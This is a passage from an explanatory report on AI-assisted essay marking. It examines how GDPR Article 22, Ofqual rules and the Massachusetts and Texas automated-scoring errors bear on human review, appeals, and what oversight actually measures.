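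Collaborative scoring seems to fall outside Article 22 because a teacher sets the final mark, but the Court of Justice made that less certain in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

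The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection. The agency would not have to explain the score, because it would not count as having made a decision, and the lender generally could not explain it.

By this reasoning, the model's 12 for the phone essay could count as the decision if the teacher confirms it almost automatically. No court or regulator appears to have said so about a teacher, and marks differ from loans in ways that could matter. A mark that determines university entry probably affects a pupil significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but a mark on a practice essay probably does not. The school may also run the marking system itself, leaving no separate agency to hold responsible.

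The Court did not define how strongly a decision-maker may rely on a score. The German court that referred the case had stated that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The comparable measure for essay scoring might be how often teachers accept the model's scores, but this rate barely distinguishes careful review from none when the model is usually right. If the model is right on 95 of 100 essays, a careful teacher will accept about 95 scores and a teacher who reads nothing will accept all 100. The two teachers differ only on the five essays that the model scored wrongly.

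European data protection authorities gave a more practical test in their 2018 guidelines. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A token gesture does not count as human involvement. If a court applied this test to marking, a teacher who had read only the model's quotations from the phone essay would probably fail it.

### England's exam regulator

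The UK has replaced Article 22 with its own version, which depends on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". England also has a more specific rule for exams. Ofqual, which regulates GCSEs and A levels, repeats in *Using AI in marking* (2026) that using AI alone to award marks breaks its regulations, because they require human judgement. Ofqual sees promise in using AI to check human marking and train markers, but considers AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking".

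Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person" who marks or reviews marking. Gateway, which awards vocational qualifications, applies the rule beyond exams to work that schools and colleges mark themselves. The rule therefore covers a teacher who marks coursework for such a qualification, but it would not cover the phone essay if that were ordinary classwork.

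It is less clear whether collaborative scoring complies. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, mostly describes the ban as covering AI as the sole marker, but one passage extends it to AI as a "sole or primary marker". A teacher's confirmation of the 12 might satisfy the narrower wording but might not satisfy the broader one, since the model marks the essay first and the teacher only checks.

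Williamson says a key regulatory question is what type and degree of human involvement would be enough. People could mark all or some of the scripts a second time, or experts could only monitor the statistics. She cites research that recommends human verification of automated scores, even though, according to the same research, this removes much of the efficiency gain. She also wants any monitoring to cover how well people and AI work in combination. This advice comes closer than the other rules to addressing whether reviewers correct errors, but it appears in a discussion paper and sets no standard.

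Some exam boards avoid the problem by having AI check marks that people have already given. Tes' *Exams* reports that the board AQA planned a trial of this approach.

### How a Massachusetts teacher found wrong scores

Massachusetts lets a computer score most essays in its state tests, known as MCAS. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that a fault gave about 1,400 of 750,000 essays the wrong score in 2025. The state education department confirmed the errors to Boston.com and called the cause a temporary technical issue.

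A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some scores did not fit the pupils' essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The state's contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored, and the department says the problem was resolved in early August.

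The department put the effect at one or two students per affected district on average. This does not fit its other figures of 1,400 essays across 145 districts, which average nearly ten essays per district.

According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a person was already checking the scoring, by also scoring 10 per cent of essays in grades 3 to 8 and every essay in grade 10. A random 10 per cent sample would include about 140 of the 1,400 wrong scores. Anyone looking at a 0 beside an essay worth 6 would see the error, but 140 essays are only 0.2 per cent of a sample of 75,000, so they would barely change average agreement.

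The department says it learned of the fault during a period in which districts can report problems with preliminary results. It does not say that the 10 per cent check found it. Unlike the state's scorers, the Lowell teacher knew the pupils and so could tell when a 0 was out of character.

The engine learned to score from thousands of essays that people had marked. The department's description leaves open whether it is a language model.

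### Disputed scores in Texas

Since December 2023, Texas has scored most written answers with an automated engine that is not a chatbot. The Texas Education Agency says the engine's statistical models combine measures of writing quality, such as spelling and sentence variation, with measures of meaning. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency collected 3,000 answers for its first models, which people had scored in two rounds.

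By late July 2025, districts and families had asked for human rescoring of about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests, and nearly 6,200 scores had changed, according to the Longview News-Journal. Texas never lowers a score on review, so some scores would rise even if the engine were as good as a person. In an invented example, if two equally good human scorers disagreed on 40 per cent of essays and the second gave the higher score in half of those cases, 20 per cent of scores would rise. Districts also tend to submit tests whose scores they expect to rise.

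The third-grade results in Dallas are harder to explain this way. Scores rose on about 85 per cent of the roughly 450 tests that the district sent back, nearly 40 per cent of them by 4 or more points out of 10. The scoring rules may account for the size of some increases, because they could make a single borderline judgement look like a large error. In the 2024 tests, an essay with 0 for ideas automatically received 0 for conventions, such as grammar, and the final score could count each mark twice. If a rescorer raised ideas from 0 to 1 and then also gave 1 for conventions, the total could rise by 4.

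Other essays that scored zero never reached a human scorer. The automatic zero for very short essays also applied to essays copied mostly from the passage or question, and about 15 per cent of third-grade essays received an automatic zero in spring 2024. It is unknown whether such essays contributed to the Dallas increases in 2025.

CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that after the Arlington district appealed, the agency regraded 4,300 tests by hand and six campuses rose by a letter grade. The state's education commissioner acknowledged errors in how some scores had been processed, but officials have not confirmed that the engine misjudged essays in general.

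*After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) describes the most recent correction, in which about 27,200 students gained credit in an annual review of more than 1.6 million exams. The review covered answers of a word, number or phrase, and experts could, for instance, decide to accept "ferst" for "first". The agency says the engine had scored none of the regraded answers.

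The cases in these two states show how errors go unnoticed when people read only a sample. No teacher in either state was deciding whether to accept a proposed score, so the cases don't show how often reviewers accept a wrong score they are shown.

### Pupils' routes of appeal

In Texas, a review costs $50 unless the score changes. Officials quoted by San Antonio Report say the fee is older than automated scoring. A Dallas principal told reporters that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk the money. The district requested reviews for 59 pupils there, taking on the financial risk itself. Scores rose for 22 of them, and seven went from failing their English test to passing.

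In England, a pupil can usually ask for a review of an exam mark through the school. The reviewer looks for errors in the original marking rather than re-marking the script, and the mark can go down as well as up. Ofqual warns that AI could make marks harder to challenge, because the evidence for them may be unreliable, unavailable or difficult to interpret.

Pupils in the EU may have two routes besides their school's own procedure. When a school relies on consent or a contract for a fully automated decision, Article 22 of the GDPR lets the pupil demand human intervention and contest the result. When a high-risk AI system contributed to a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 of the AI Act gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the July amendment postponed, so it is unclear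 when pupils can first use it.

For the phone essay, the school could truthfully explain that a model proposed the 12 and a teacher confirmed it. Copying the model's justification would be riskier, because it may not reflect how the model reached the score. Neither article requires the person who handles the complaint to mark the essay without seeing the 12, even though senior examiners in the Classical Greek exam study gave marks closer to the existing ones when they could see them.

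### What the rules leave unmeasured

The rules differ in how much they ask of people and in what anyone has to measure:

| Rule | Human involvement | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Competent overseers who can override the score | The system's accuracy |
| GDPR, Article 22 | More than a token gesture | Nothing routinely |
| Ofqual | Human judgement in awarding marks | No set amount of judgement |
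| Massachusetts, grades 3 to 8 | A person scores 10 per cent of essays | Agreement on the sample |
| Texas | People score about a quarter of answers | Agreement with the engine and between people |

None of these measurements shows how often teachers rely too much on the model's scores. A school could assign a trained teacher to every essay and keep complete logs, and still not know whether that teacher would have changed the 12 to a 15.
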